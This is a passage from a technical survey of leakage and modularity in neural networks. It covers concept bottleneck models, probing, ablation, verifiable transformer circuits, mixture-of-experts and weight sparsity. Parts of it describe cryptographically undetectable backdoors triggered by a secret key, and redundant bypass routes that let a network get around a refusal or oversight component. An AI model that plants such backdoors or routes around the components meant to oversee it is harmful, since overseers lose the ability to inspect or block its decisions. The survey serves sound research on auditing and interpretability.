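Selectivity can mislead, however. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe with 94.28% accuracy on parts of speech and 74.48% on the control task. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another experiment in the same study suggested the opposite. Selectivity relies on the assumption that a network's signals can't help predict random labels, but a signal that identifies the word also determines its random label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but always has the same label in a control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with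 Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the signals.

A probe's ability to memorise matters less when testing for leakage, because an attacker can memorise too. If a probe recovers a secret from the signals produced by new inputs, the secret has leaked, however much computation the probe needed. Control tasks are more useful for testing functional claims, such as that a module represents grammar.

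### An exact guarantee against linear probes

Belrose and colleagues (2023) developed LEACE, a method that prevents any linear probe from recovering the secret. It makes the smallest change to the signals, measured by average squared distance, that gives them the same mean for every value of the secret.

If the average signal h is the same for s = 0 and s = 1, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than the best probe that ignores h and always gives the same answer. A linear probe's average output before σ depends only on the average signal, so it is also the same for both values of s. The loss is a convex function of the output before σ, so replacing the varying outputs with their average can't increase the loss.

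The guarantee is exact, but it doesn't cover nonlinear probes. In the example of the two matching signals, the mean is (0, 0) whether or not they match, so LEACE would leave the signals unchanged, and multiplying them would still reveal s perfectly. The guarantee doesn't cover accuracy either, because accuracy isn't a convex loss. In the same example, a linear rule that predicts a match only when h₁ + h₂ is above 1 gets three of the four cases right.

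The means must also come from representative data. They can separate again if the inputs change after deployment or further training changes the layers that produce h.

### How much information a sample can prove

Large leaks are hard to measure for a different reason. McAllester and Stratos (2020) proved that if a method computes a lower bound on mutual information from N samples, and the bound holds with high confidence for every possible distribution, then the bound can't exceed order log N, however large the true value is.

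To see why, suppose a channel perfectly copies messages of 1,561 bits, the capacity of the 100 tokens in the earlier example. In a million samples, the auditor will see a million different messages. But suppose the sender secretly picks every message from a random list of 50 trillion. The auditor will still almost certainly see a million different messages, as the chance of any repeat is about 1%. This sender's messages carry only

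log₂(50 × 10¹²) ≈ 45.5 bits.

The two samples look the same, so a method that is valid for both senders can't report much more than 45.5 bits for either. Each doubling of the sample adds only about two bits to this limit.

An auditor who chooses the secrets can avoid this problem, because H(s) is then known in advance rather than estimated from the sample. The bound from a probe's loss can therefore be as large as H(s).

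### A leak behind a rare key

Certifying that leakage is close to zero requires an upper bound, which a sample can't provide without further assumptions. Suppose module A's output reveals module B's 64-bit secret only when A's input contains one particular 64-bit key. A random input contains the key with probability 2⁻⁶⁴, so a billion random tests have about a 5 in 100 billion chance of triggering the leak. If none of them triggers it, the network behaves like an isolated one in every test, and no statistic calculated from the results can distinguish the two networks.

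Mutual information is also misleading here because it is an average. Over random inputs, the leak averages 64 × 2⁻⁶⁴ bits, which is practically zero, but an attacker who knows the key gets all 64 bits.

A random sample can miss even a large average leak. If a key that occurs with probability 1 in 100,000 releases a million bits, the average leak is 10 bits, but 3,000 random tests have a 97% chance of missing the key.

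Random tests can limit how often a failure occurs. Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 random trials, each with one input for A and two for B, and A's output never depends on which of B's inputs the network receives. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

If an auditor runs 3,000 trials and sees no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, because a rate of 0.1% would produce no failures in that many trials only about 5% of the time. In general, the upper limit after n trials without a failure is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion trials.

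This limit applies only to inputs from the same distribution as the tests. The failure rate on inputs an attacker chooses could be 100%. If a capacity bound shows that the channel can carry at most 1,561 bits, and the output involves no randomness, a failure rate of 0.1% limits the average leak on the test distribution to about 1.6 bits.

Ordinary training is very unlikely to create a 64-bit key by accident, but a dishonest supplier could add one deliberately. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only someone with a secret key can trigger. They proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient tester could find by querying the model. For some training methods, even a tester who can read the weights would fail to find it. These results are a strong reason not to certify an untrusted model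 from tests alone. The leak is still impossible if the computation graph has no path for it, because a key cannot add a path to the graph.

### How a concept bottleneck leaks

Concept bottleneck models, or CBMs, are the most studied case of leakage through a structure meant to prevent it. In a CBM, a concept detector turns an image into a list of signals, one for each concept that people can name, such as "black wings" or "hooked bill" in a bird classifier. A label predictor then uses only those signals to identify the species. The design should let an expert see which concepts led to an answer and correct any that are wrong.

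*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts. In training, the model can learn to encode signs of spread in the signal for aggressiveness. A doctor who corrects that signal also changes the hidden information, and the recommendation may change for the wrong reason.

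Training often rewards leakage. Suppose a model has to tell crows from ravens and its only concept is "black wings", which is true of both. The designer trains the concept detector and the label predictor together to minimise the sum of the concept loss and the label loss. A detector that leaked nothing would output 0.99 for every bird, and the label predictor could do no better than chance. If the detector instead outputs 0.97 for crows and 0.99 for ravens, both still count as "yes", so concept accuracy stays at 100%. The average concept loss rises by about 0.01 (in natural logarithms), while the label loss can fall by up to ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

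*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) describes the general flaw that training requires each signal to contain enough information to predict its concept but doesn't require it to exclude other information. In the worst case, one signal could encode the whole image.

### Concept-task and inter-concept leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure two kinds of leakage. Write cᵢ for the true value of concept i, ĉᵢ for the model's signal and y for the correct label. Concept-task leakage is the extra information that the signal contains about the label:

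CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

Inter-concept leakage is the extra information that two signals contain about each other:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

Both run from 0 to 1, and a model's score is the average over its concepts or pairs of concepts. The subtraction matters because a useful concept should reveal something about the label, and real concepts often occur together. In the bird example, "black wings" reveals nothing about the species, but the signal reveals it completely, so CTL is 1.

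Accuracy alone can fail to reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two CBMs on images of simple three-dimensional shapes, both with perfect concept and label accuracy. When they replaced the concept signals with the true concept values, one model did as well as a label predictor trained on the true values, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. CTL correlated with this shortfall on all eight datasets, with coefficients from 0.49 to 0.84.

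Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, consider all the concepts together and measure

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

They estimate the two terms from the losses of two classifiers, the first trained on the true concepts alone and the second on the true concepts and the signals. Each loss tends to overestimate its term, so a weak first classifier raises the estimated leak and a weak second one lowers it. The difference is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true leak. On synthetic data, the estimates generally fell as the researchers reduced the true leak, but their size depended on the type of classifier, and some were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

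The methods of Parisini and colleagues have a similar weakness. Their estimator uses the distances between neighbouring data points, and its bias depends on the number of dimensions, so they avoid comparing a concept's single true value with a signal made up of many numbers.

### Scores across architectures

Several newer designs let the concept signals carry more information. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a vector, and a probabilistic CBM (ProbCBM) by a distribution over vectors. An energy-based CBM (ECBM) learns how well images, concepts and labels fit together.

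Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, compared these designs on pictures of fictional robots. The true classification rule depends on body parts such as antennae and feet. The training set includes only six of the ten foot shapes, and the concept list covers only those six, as it might if annotators had worked from a limited sample.

| Model | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
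|---|---|---|
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Standard CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

These figures come from one training run each, so small differences may not mean much. Skirzyński and colleagues explain that the ECBM predicts the label directly from the image until someone corrects a concept. Its leakage score is very low because the label predictor doesn't use the concept signals, so they don't have to carry extra information. Bypassing the concepts defeats the purpose of a bottleneck more thoroughly than leakage does.

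Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage elsewhere in the network. They trained classifiers to recover facts outside the concept list from the model's internal representation, and calculated how much this reduced uncertainty about those facts. In one task, the model had to recognise an object's shape in a synthetic scene using concepts for its colour and size but not its shape. The table gives the reduction in uncertainty about the floor and wall colours, and the accuracy on shape. The last column gives the same leakage measure for CIFAR-10, a set of small photos.

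| Model | Leakage, shapes | Label accuracy, shapes | Leakage, photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.5% | 100.0% | 19.8% |
| Standard CBM | 18.1% | 100.0% | 18.5% |
| CEM | 15.8% | 100.0% | 27.2% |
| ECBM | 47.1% | 100.0% | 18.1% |
| Stochastic CBM | 21.8% | 29.7% | 18.3% |

By this measure, the ECBM leaked more on the shapes than an ordinary network with no concepts. No design was consistently best. The CEM leaked slightly less than the standard CBM on the shapes but much more on the photos.

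The label accuracies are better evidence of leakage than the estimates. Colour and size reveal almost nothing about shape, so a model that identifies every shape must get that information some other way. The stochastic CBM passes only yes-or-no concept values to its label predictor, and its label accuracy is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four shapes. Its leakage score of 21.8% describes the representation before that step, so most of the leaked information never reaches the label predictor.

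A low leakage score can also come from a model that has learned very little. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) measures how much better a model's signals predict the label than the true concepts do, starting with the concepts least related to the label. On another task with synthetic shapes, a CBM trained on concept labels from a vision-language model scored 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 for a standard CBM. But its label predictions were close to random, while the standard CBM's were almost perfect.

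### Giving a model its own answers

Skirzyński and colleagues also tested for leakage directly, without estimating mutual information. They rounded each of a model's concept signals to "yes" or "no" and gave these answers back to the model as if an expert had supplied them. Rounding changes no concept, so a model that uses only the concepts should perform as before.

With concept labels from CLIP, an automatic image-labelling model, a CBM built for such labels lost 11.3 percentage points of accuracy on the robots involved. Supplying the true answers lowered its accuracy by 14.7 points. Most of the harm therefore came from deleting the extra information in the signals, not from changing the concepts.

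On the concept list with only six foot shapes, the same test changed the standard CBM's accuracy by 0.0 points, even though its concept-task leakage was 0.05. Its signals contained extra information, but its label predictor apparently did not use it.

Expert corrections are a less sensitive test for leakage. Parisini and colleagues point out that a fall in a CBM's accuracy after corrections is a sure sign of leakage, but a rise doesn't rule it out. CEMs with more leakage may even benefit more from corrections.

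A probe can also miss leaked information because of its training data, as happened with the robots. The CEM's vectors should not reveal whether an unfamiliar foot is pointy or flat, since none of its concepts covers that foot. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a linear probe on robots with familiar feet and tested it on robots with unfamiliar ones. Its accuracy ranged from 30% to 90% over four runs. The same type of probe reached at least 99% in every run when trained on robots with unfamiliar feet. An auditor with only the original training data could have wrongly concluded that the vectors didn't contain the information.

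### Proposed repairs

The simplest fix is a hard CBM, which passes only a yes or no for each concept and trains the concept detector and label predictor separately. The label loss doesn't affect the detector, so training doesn't push it to encode extra label information in the concepts. Parisini and colleagues found CTL and ICL close to zero in such models. With k concepts, the channel also carries at most k bits, whatever the weights. Even so, Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work that found some leakage through yes-or-no signals. For example, a label predictor trained on the detector's answers can learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

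Almudévar and colleagues keep continuous signals but add a penalty. Their Minimal CBM gives each signal zⱼ a fixed target tⱼ, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and adds

γ Σⱼ ½(zⱼ − tⱼ)²

to the loss, along with random noise in the signals. In the example of the birds, the raw signals behind 0.97 and 0.99 are about 3.5 and 4.6. The penalty pulls both towards 3, which removes the difference between crows and ravens.

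On the shapes, a strong penalty reduced the measured leakage to 0.0%, but label accuracy fell from 100% to 30.1%. A weak penalty reduced the measured leakage to 2.5% and left accuracy at 100%. The weakly penalised model must still have been leaking the object's shape, which went undetected because the measure covered only the colours of the floor and walls. On the photos, even the strong penalty barely reduced leakage, from 18.5% for a standard CBM to 17.6%. Like the penalties on cross-weights, this one gives no guarantee after further training.

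Parisini and colleagues recommend looking for the cause of leakage before training the full model. A designer can train a label predictor on the true concept values. If even a complex predictor does badly, the concepts don't contain enough information for the task, and a model with continuous signals will probably leak to make up for it. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of the 15 model types they compared, and using a linear label predictor on a nonlinear task increased it in 7 of 9. Putting more weight on the concept loss usually reduced leakage, but only up to a point. They also advise against signals that can express much more than the concept, such as a long vector for a yes-or-no fact.

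### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that removing all leakage is the wrong goal. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses nothing else will often be too inaccurate for anyone to want. The aim should be what Espinosa Zarlenga calls benign leakage, in which each signal splits into a concept part C̄ᵢ and a residual part Rᵢ with two properties:

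- **Sufficiency.** The residuals contain everything the image reveals about the label beyond the concepts: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).
- **Localisation.** What a concept contributes to predicting the label stays in its own part, so correcting that part changes the right thing: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ).

Here X is the image, Y the label, C the true concepts and R all the residuals. Ĉ₋ᵢ denotes the signals of every concept except i, and C₋ᵢ denotes their true values.

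To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training loss for predicting the label after replacing all the concepts with their true values. Under certain assumptions, minimising this loss provably maximises sufficiency. Localisation has no such proof, but Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it occurs because networks tend to learn the simplest solution.

The main experiment classified 200 bird species using 22 of the usual 112 concepts. The leaky model had 500 extra signals with no assigned meaning.

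| | Leaky model with the added loss | Non-leaky model |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Concept detection (ROC-AUC) | 93.65% | 93.90% |

Correcting concepts improved the leaky model too. For each species, its label predictor shared an average of 4.31 of its five most heavily weighted concepts with the non-leaky model's, compared with 4.45 for two non-leaky models trained from different random starts. Without the added loss, the overlap was 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that, by the usual measures, the leaky model is no less interpretable.

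The experiment is good evidence that leakage need not prevent experts from correcting a model, but weaker evidence that the model remains interpretable. The top five weights show which individual signals matter most, but 500 small contributions can together have a large effect. These small contributions, which nobody can interpret, probably account for most of the 26-point gain in accuracy.

On the robots with the incomplete concept list, the advantage was smaller and depended on whether anyone corrected the concepts. Without corrections, the CEM classified 85.8% of robots correctly and the standard CBM 77.6%. When every concept was set to its true value on the robots chosen for correction, the CEM reached 87.6% and the CBM 85.7%. An ordinary network with no concepts reached about 88%.

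Whether leakage is acceptable depends on what the bottleneck is for. If a doctor only needs to correct the model's mistakes, benign leakage may be acceptable in exchange for better accuracy. If the bottleneck is supposed to show everything that influenced a decision, 500 unnamed signals defeat its purpose, however well they are separated from the concepts.

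## Removing components to test modularity and sparsity

A probe can show that a module's signals contain certain information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change part of the network and measure how its behaviour changes.

### Ablation and activation replacement

Suppose a component produces the signal h(x) for input x. Researchers commonly intervene on it in one of three ways:

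- Zero ablation sets the signal to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs.
- Activation replacement, or activation patching, sets it to the value h(x′) from a different input x′.

The choice of ablation method can change the result. If a signal always lies between 4 and 6, later layers may depend on its being near 5. Zeroing it moves it by at least 4, although it normally varies by no more than 2, so the network may fail only because zero is an unusual value. Mean ablation fixes the signal at its average, about 5, and removes only the variation. Activation replacement uses a realistic value from a different input.

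Researchers test whether a component is necessary for a task by removing only that component, and whether it is sufficient by removing everything else.

Showing that two parts of a model are independent takes at least two ablations. Saha and colleagues use a test from neuroscience called double dissociation, in which disabling each part must harm a different task. A single ablation proves little, because the harmed task may be harder and suffer from any damage.

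Activation replacement can also test isolation: if replacing part B's signals with those from another input changes part A's output, B can influence A.

### Why a harmless ablation is ambiguous

Suppose two components each return 1 when they detect a forbidden request, and the network refuses if either of them does:

y = max(r₁, r₂).

| Component removed | Output on a forbidden request |
|---|---|
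| None | 1 (refuses) |
| r₁ | 1 (refuses) |
| r₂ | 1 (refuses) |
| Both | 0 (complies) |

If two components are redundant, a tester who removes one at a time will see no effect and might conclude that neither matters. Removing both reveals the redundancy, but a tester rarely knows which components to remove together. Twenty components form 190 pairs and more than a million groups of other sizes.

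Removing components in groups can also be misleading. If one component adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, removing both has no effect, although removing either one alone changes the output by 3.

Redundancy matters especially when a designer wants a decision to go through a component that people can read or block, because a backup route lets the network bypass that component and still reach the same decision. Ablation can reveal a bypass, but learning whether training created it requires comparing the trained network with the network before training.

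### Installing a readable program in a transformer

Somani (2026) made that comparison in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*. The main task was to close a quotation in computer code with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. Somani wanted an attention head (one of several parallel attention operations in a layer) to do this with a short, readable program. The program selects earlier tokens by their identity and position, and trained weights then compute the result from those tokens.

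Somani easily installed the programs in a small model with about 8,000 parameters, but had difficulty making the model depend on them. Ordinary retraining restored the model's behaviour, but the programs could still be removed without disrupting it. When Somani added a training penalty that made each program individually important, the function moved to a later head. Keeping the function where Somani wanted it required penalties on removing the programs both separately and together, and a program in that later head.

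The larger experiment used a model with 144 attention heads, the same size as GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Somani first removed the model's normalisation steps, which complicate exact proofs, and performance barely dropped.

The next step was to search for a small circuit that already did the task. Each round tested the chosen circuit on prompts that were not used to choose it. The best small circuit for quotation marks missed one of 512 prompts. On a similar task with brackets, successive circuits got 247 of 256, 255 of 256 and 512 of 512 new prompts right, but the last one included all 144 heads.

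Somani therefore replaced two heads with programs and retrained the whole model. Two attempts of 10,000 steps failed to restore exact behaviour. A third, which also fixed a bug, succeeded on all 1,280 prompts. Penalties had made this model less confident without the programs, but removing both still changed none of its decisions.

An audit of the original model explained why:

| Model | Heads or programs removed | Correct, of 1,280 |
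|---|---|---|
| Original | Both selected heads | 1,256 |
| Original | The whole selected circuit | 710 |
| Programs installed, no retraining | Both programs | 1,256 |
| Whole model retrained | Both programs | 1,280 |

The original model already had a backup route that handled 98.1% of the prompts. Retraining only extended it to the remaining 24 prompts. Anyone who tested only the retrained model might have attributed the entire bypass to retraining.

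Somani then went back to the installed programs and froze every weight outside them, using hashes to confirm it. Only weights inside the program heads could train. If N₋(x) is the model's output on x with those heads removed, then

N₋(x) after training = N₋(x) before training, for every input x.

Training can change only the weights inside the program heads, so removing the heads also removes everything that training did. This proves that training can't create a new bypass, whatever the input and however long the training lasts. The old bypass remains, however. After this training, the model got all 1,280 prompts right with the programs and 1,256 without them, exactly as before.

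One of the two programs turned out to be unnecessary. The final circuit has three connections, from the token embeddings to the first feedforward layer, then to one program head, then to the output. Using exact fractions, Somani proved four properties of it:

- It chooses the same quotation mark as a reference program on all 1,280 prompts.
- Changes to the text that should not matter leave its choice the same.
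- Each connection is necessary, since removing any of them makes the circuit wrong on 640 prompts.
- Its choice stays the same if every number in its final internal signal changes by up to 0.01.

The whole check took 67 seconds, partly because the program replaced the multiplications between uncertain quantities that make attention hard for a solver.

The certificate covers only one modified model, 1,280 listed prompts and a choice between two tokens, so a third token could still score higher than both. Somani found a counterexample outside the list and did not repeat the proof for brackets at this scale. The third property also applies only to the circuit on its own. In the complete model, removing the program changes at most 24 of the 1,280 answers from right to wrong, so a designer could not stop the model from closing quotations by removing it.

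### Dividing a network into parts

Somani's proof concerns a component that someone installed. Lee and colleagues instead look for parts in ordinary trained classifiers. They learn a mask for each class that keeps only some of the network's neurons or channels, without changing the weights, and then combine the parts' scores. In their experiments, they set a limit for each of the three conditions in their definition:

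- The combined parts disagree with the original on at most 10% of the inputs nearest its decision boundary.
- Any two parts share at most 50% of the units that either of them uses.
- Each part leaves out at least 30% of the network.

The table gives their results for the language model BERT on two tasks that involve sorting texts by topic. Wanda is a standard method for pruning (removing) less important weights.

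| Task and method | Disagreement | Largest overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia, 14 classes, learned masks | 5.2% | 36% | Pass |
| AG News, 4 classes, learned masks | 21.3% | 40% | Fail |
| DBPedia, Wanda on single weights | 1.0% | 99% | Fail |
| DBPedia, Wanda on whole units | 38.0% | 99% | Fail |

Agreement with the original is not enough. In the third row, the parts reproduced the original's answers almost perfectly because they were nearly the same sub-network, copied 14 times. Even in the successful case, the part for one class disagreed with the original on 51% of inputs near the boundary, and the other parts' scores compensated for this.

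Two image classifiers, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, failed in every setting. Their parts either agreed with the original network but overlapped almost completely, or were separate but made too many mistakes. Lee and colleagues conclude that the architecture determines whether a network can be decomposed. Their evidence is thin, because the same BERT architecture passed one task and failed the other, and the image models also had different tasks. A failed search for masks also doesn't prove that no decomposition exists.

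A search may fail because it removes the wrong kind of part. In the recurrent network described earlier, Saha and colleagues could separate two tasks clearly only after rotating the activity, and a more general linear transformation raised the separation score to 0.47. In a network with a different activation function, removing groups of neurons was enough to separate the tasks, with a score of 0.59. Their evidence for similar separation in vision and language models comes from comparing stored representations, not from ablation, so it is weaker evidence of what those models depend on.

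In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) tested whether clustered weights produce specialised modules. They divided a layer of an image classifier into four modules and measured how much an image's class revealed about which module responded most strongly. The maximum of this measure for four modules is ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

| Training | Information about the class |
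|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.036 |
| Penalty that clusters the weights | 0.049 |
| Only the strongest module stays active | 0.649 |

Clustering the weights barely helped. Making the modules compete for each image did, at a cost of about one percentage point of accuracy.

Rossigneux and Haroun also removed each module and compared the accuracy lost on its own classes with the accuracy lost on the others. In one layer, the competing modules' own classes lost 11.0 points more than other classes, but removing arbitrary blocks of neurons from the ordinary network produced a gap of 10.6 points. Without this comparison, the 11.0-point gap would have looked like evidence of specialisation. In the next layer, the gap was 18.2 points for the modules and 6.8 points for the arbitrary blocks, which is much better evidence.

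### Whether experts specialise

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model look like ready-made modules, and much of the evidence about them comes from recording which ones the router chooses. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that in three models a small group of experts, which they call a standing committee, received most of the routing whatever the subject, even though the name "expert" suggests that each has its own.

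*RouterInterp* (2026) suggests that experts will have mixed roles because text contains far more topics and constructions than a layer has experts, so many of them must share an expert. According to *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026), routers send similar internal signals to similar experts, so explaining the experts is at least as hard as explaining those signals. Different models' choices of experts overlapped by about 60%, whether they were answering the same question or unrelated ones.

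The size of the experts may matter, since a smaller expert has less room for several functions. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii, 2026) reports clear specialisations, confirmed by intervention, in very small experts that can each write in only one direction.

Routing records can't show what a model depends on. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria therefore removed experts from Command A+ in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026). Command A+ is an open model with 218 billion parameters and 128 routed experts, eight of which process each token. They chose six families of 16 experts that the router favoured for particular material, and fixed their predictions in advance. To remove a family, they set its router scores to −∞, so the router had to choose other experts.

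A family counted as a module if removing it harmed its own material more than removing 16 random experts did, and harmed any other material at most a third as much as its own. The conservative version of the test required both conditions to hold even at the unfavourable ends of the 95% confidence intervals. The table gives the increase in the model's loss per token.

| Family | Own material | Threshold from random experts | Most-harmed other material | Conservative test |
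|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | Fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | Fail |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | Fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | Fail |
| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | Fail |

Only the Arabic module passed. Removing its 16 experts raised the model's perplexity on Arabic from 8.2 to 49. It also raised the loss on English by 0.43, which makes perplexity about 1.5 times as high, so even this module is not isolated. Some of the damage to English, though, may come from losing any 16 experts.

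The other verdicts depended on how the researchers measured harm. Without the confidence intervals, Spanish and mathematics also passed, Spanish by only 0.002. Removing the code experts made code much harder for the model to predict but had no measurable effect on its performance on 60 programming problems. That sample is too small to show that the experts are unnecessary.

Salomone and colleagues also found that the experts most widely shared between subjects were largely replaceable. Removing up to 32 of them lowered accuracy on a general test by only about 11 percentage points. Heavy routing to an expert is therefore poor evidence that the model needs it, which is also a reason for caution about the standing committee.

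The same method detected the known separation between language and task experts in another model, Qwen3, so it can find modules that exist. The study included no network without modules to check for false positives, and no tests of safety-related behaviour. The count of one in six comes from a single model.

### Networks with few connections

Sparsity should make a network easier to understand because each neuron has fewer connections to trace. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested this by training small language models on Python code. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

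They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark. For each task, they learned a mask that kept as few nodes (neurons and other individual signals) as possible while the model still did the task well. They set every other node to its average value.

The resulting circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models with the same overall loss. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, another detects which mark opened it, and an attention head copies that information to the end.

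The ablations showed that the circuits were both sufficient and necessary for the tasks. The model could still perform the tasks with everything outside the circuits removed, and removing the few nodes in a circuit from the full model severely damaged its performance.

Gao and colleagues have stronger evidence for one circuit, which counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The prediction would probably have failed in the full model if the circuit were merely an artefact of the masks.

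In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) mostly reproduced the smaller circuits but found that the search for masks can produce circuits the model doesn't use. One test used a nonsense task in which the "correct" next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. A real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

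Another test used sentences with two names, in which the last word, "him" or "her", had to match the gender of the first name. Drori used only pairs of opposite gender to search for circuits, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name. When both names had the same gender, many of the circuits gave almost no probability to the right answer, whereas the full model got 81% of those cases right. These circuits were sufficient for the examples used to find them but did not work the way the model does.

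Normalisation explains some of these failures. Removing most of a network can shrink the shared divisor, as in the earlier two-branch example, and so amplify the few remaining nodes. When Drori held the divisors at their original values, the circuits had to be much larger. This change helped one model's circuits handle new cases but made another's worse.

A comment on Drori's post suggests that the search can also pick sets of important nodes whose effects happen to cancel. It proposes removing random or adversarially chosen subsets of the nodes outside a circuit, since a circuit that depends on such a cancellation would then fail. Drori used zero ablation, unlike Gao and colleagues, so these results don't refute their circuits, but they show that a small circuit with a low loss may still be the wrong explanation.

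Pruning a network after training may not make its circuits smaller. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights of a vision transformer and trained it further to recover accuracy. A measure of how cleanly the weights divide into groups rose from 0.27 in the dense model to 0.54 at 70% pruning and 1.03 at 90%. But the circuits for individual classes did not shrink. In a comparison that controlled for normalisation and required every circuit to reproduce its model equally well, they contained 15.0% of the nodes in the dense model and 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more in the pruned ones.

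Zhang also tested the circuits by restoring weights in a model pruned without further training. Restoring the weights inside a class's own circuit undid most of the damage to that class, far more than restoring the same number elsewhere. The circuits therefore captured what each class depends on, and sparser weights had not made them simpler.

Training with sparse weights from the start looks more promising. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights individually, far more than in dense models. The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match leading ones.

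### Two surprises at Anthropic

An earlier attempt to design an interpretable network ran into the normalisation problem from another direction. Neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things. One explanation, superposition, is that the network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage this at Anthropic with a new activation function:

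SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x).

The SoLU activation function preserves a large signal in one neuron and shrinks a signal spread over many. For example, (4, 0, 0, 0) stays at about (4, 0, 0, 0), while (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). In blind tests, people could quickly find a clear explanation for 60% of neurons with SoLU, compared with 35% without it, though the gain was smaller in the largest models.

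With SoLU alone, models performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Adding layer normalisation after SoLU restored performance, but it may have done so by letting through the spread-out features that SoLU was meant to suppress. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so multiplying every signal by the same positive number doesn't change the result. SoLU shrinks (1, 1, 0, 0) to about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), but normalising either one gives (1, 1, −1, −1). The next layer therefore receives the spread-out feature at full strength, while a researcher who looks at the signals before normalisation sees small values that are easy to ignore.

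Elhage and colleagues reported this themselves. They concluded that SoLU made some features easier to interpret and may have hidden others, but still considered it an improvement. Later work suggests that ordinary neurons may be more useful than researchers then thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a language model's features as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. (A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to re-express a model's activity as a few active features from a long list.)

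In the second case, structure appeared that nobody had designed. The layers of a transformer communicate through a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. A few positions in this list hold values up to 20 times as large as any other. No position should be special, because the layers read and write the list through matrices, and rotating the whole list and adjusting the matrices to match would give the same model.

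*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) looked for the cause of the large values in the residual stream of a model with 200 million parameters. Replacing layer normalisation with a version that treats all directions alike did not remove them. Rotating the trained model barely changed its performance, which made rounding an unlikely cause. Models trained with random rotations between their layers and the residual stream performed just as well, and the large values disappeared from the stream itself.

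This left the optimizer, Adam, as the most likely cause. Adam rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so its first step has about the same size for every weight with a nonzero gradient. The gradient (5, 0) produces a step in the direction (1, 0). If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (3, 4), Adam steps in the direction (1, 1), whereas rotating the original step would give (0.6, 0.8). Plain gradient descent multiplies the whole gradient by one number, so it takes the same step either way.

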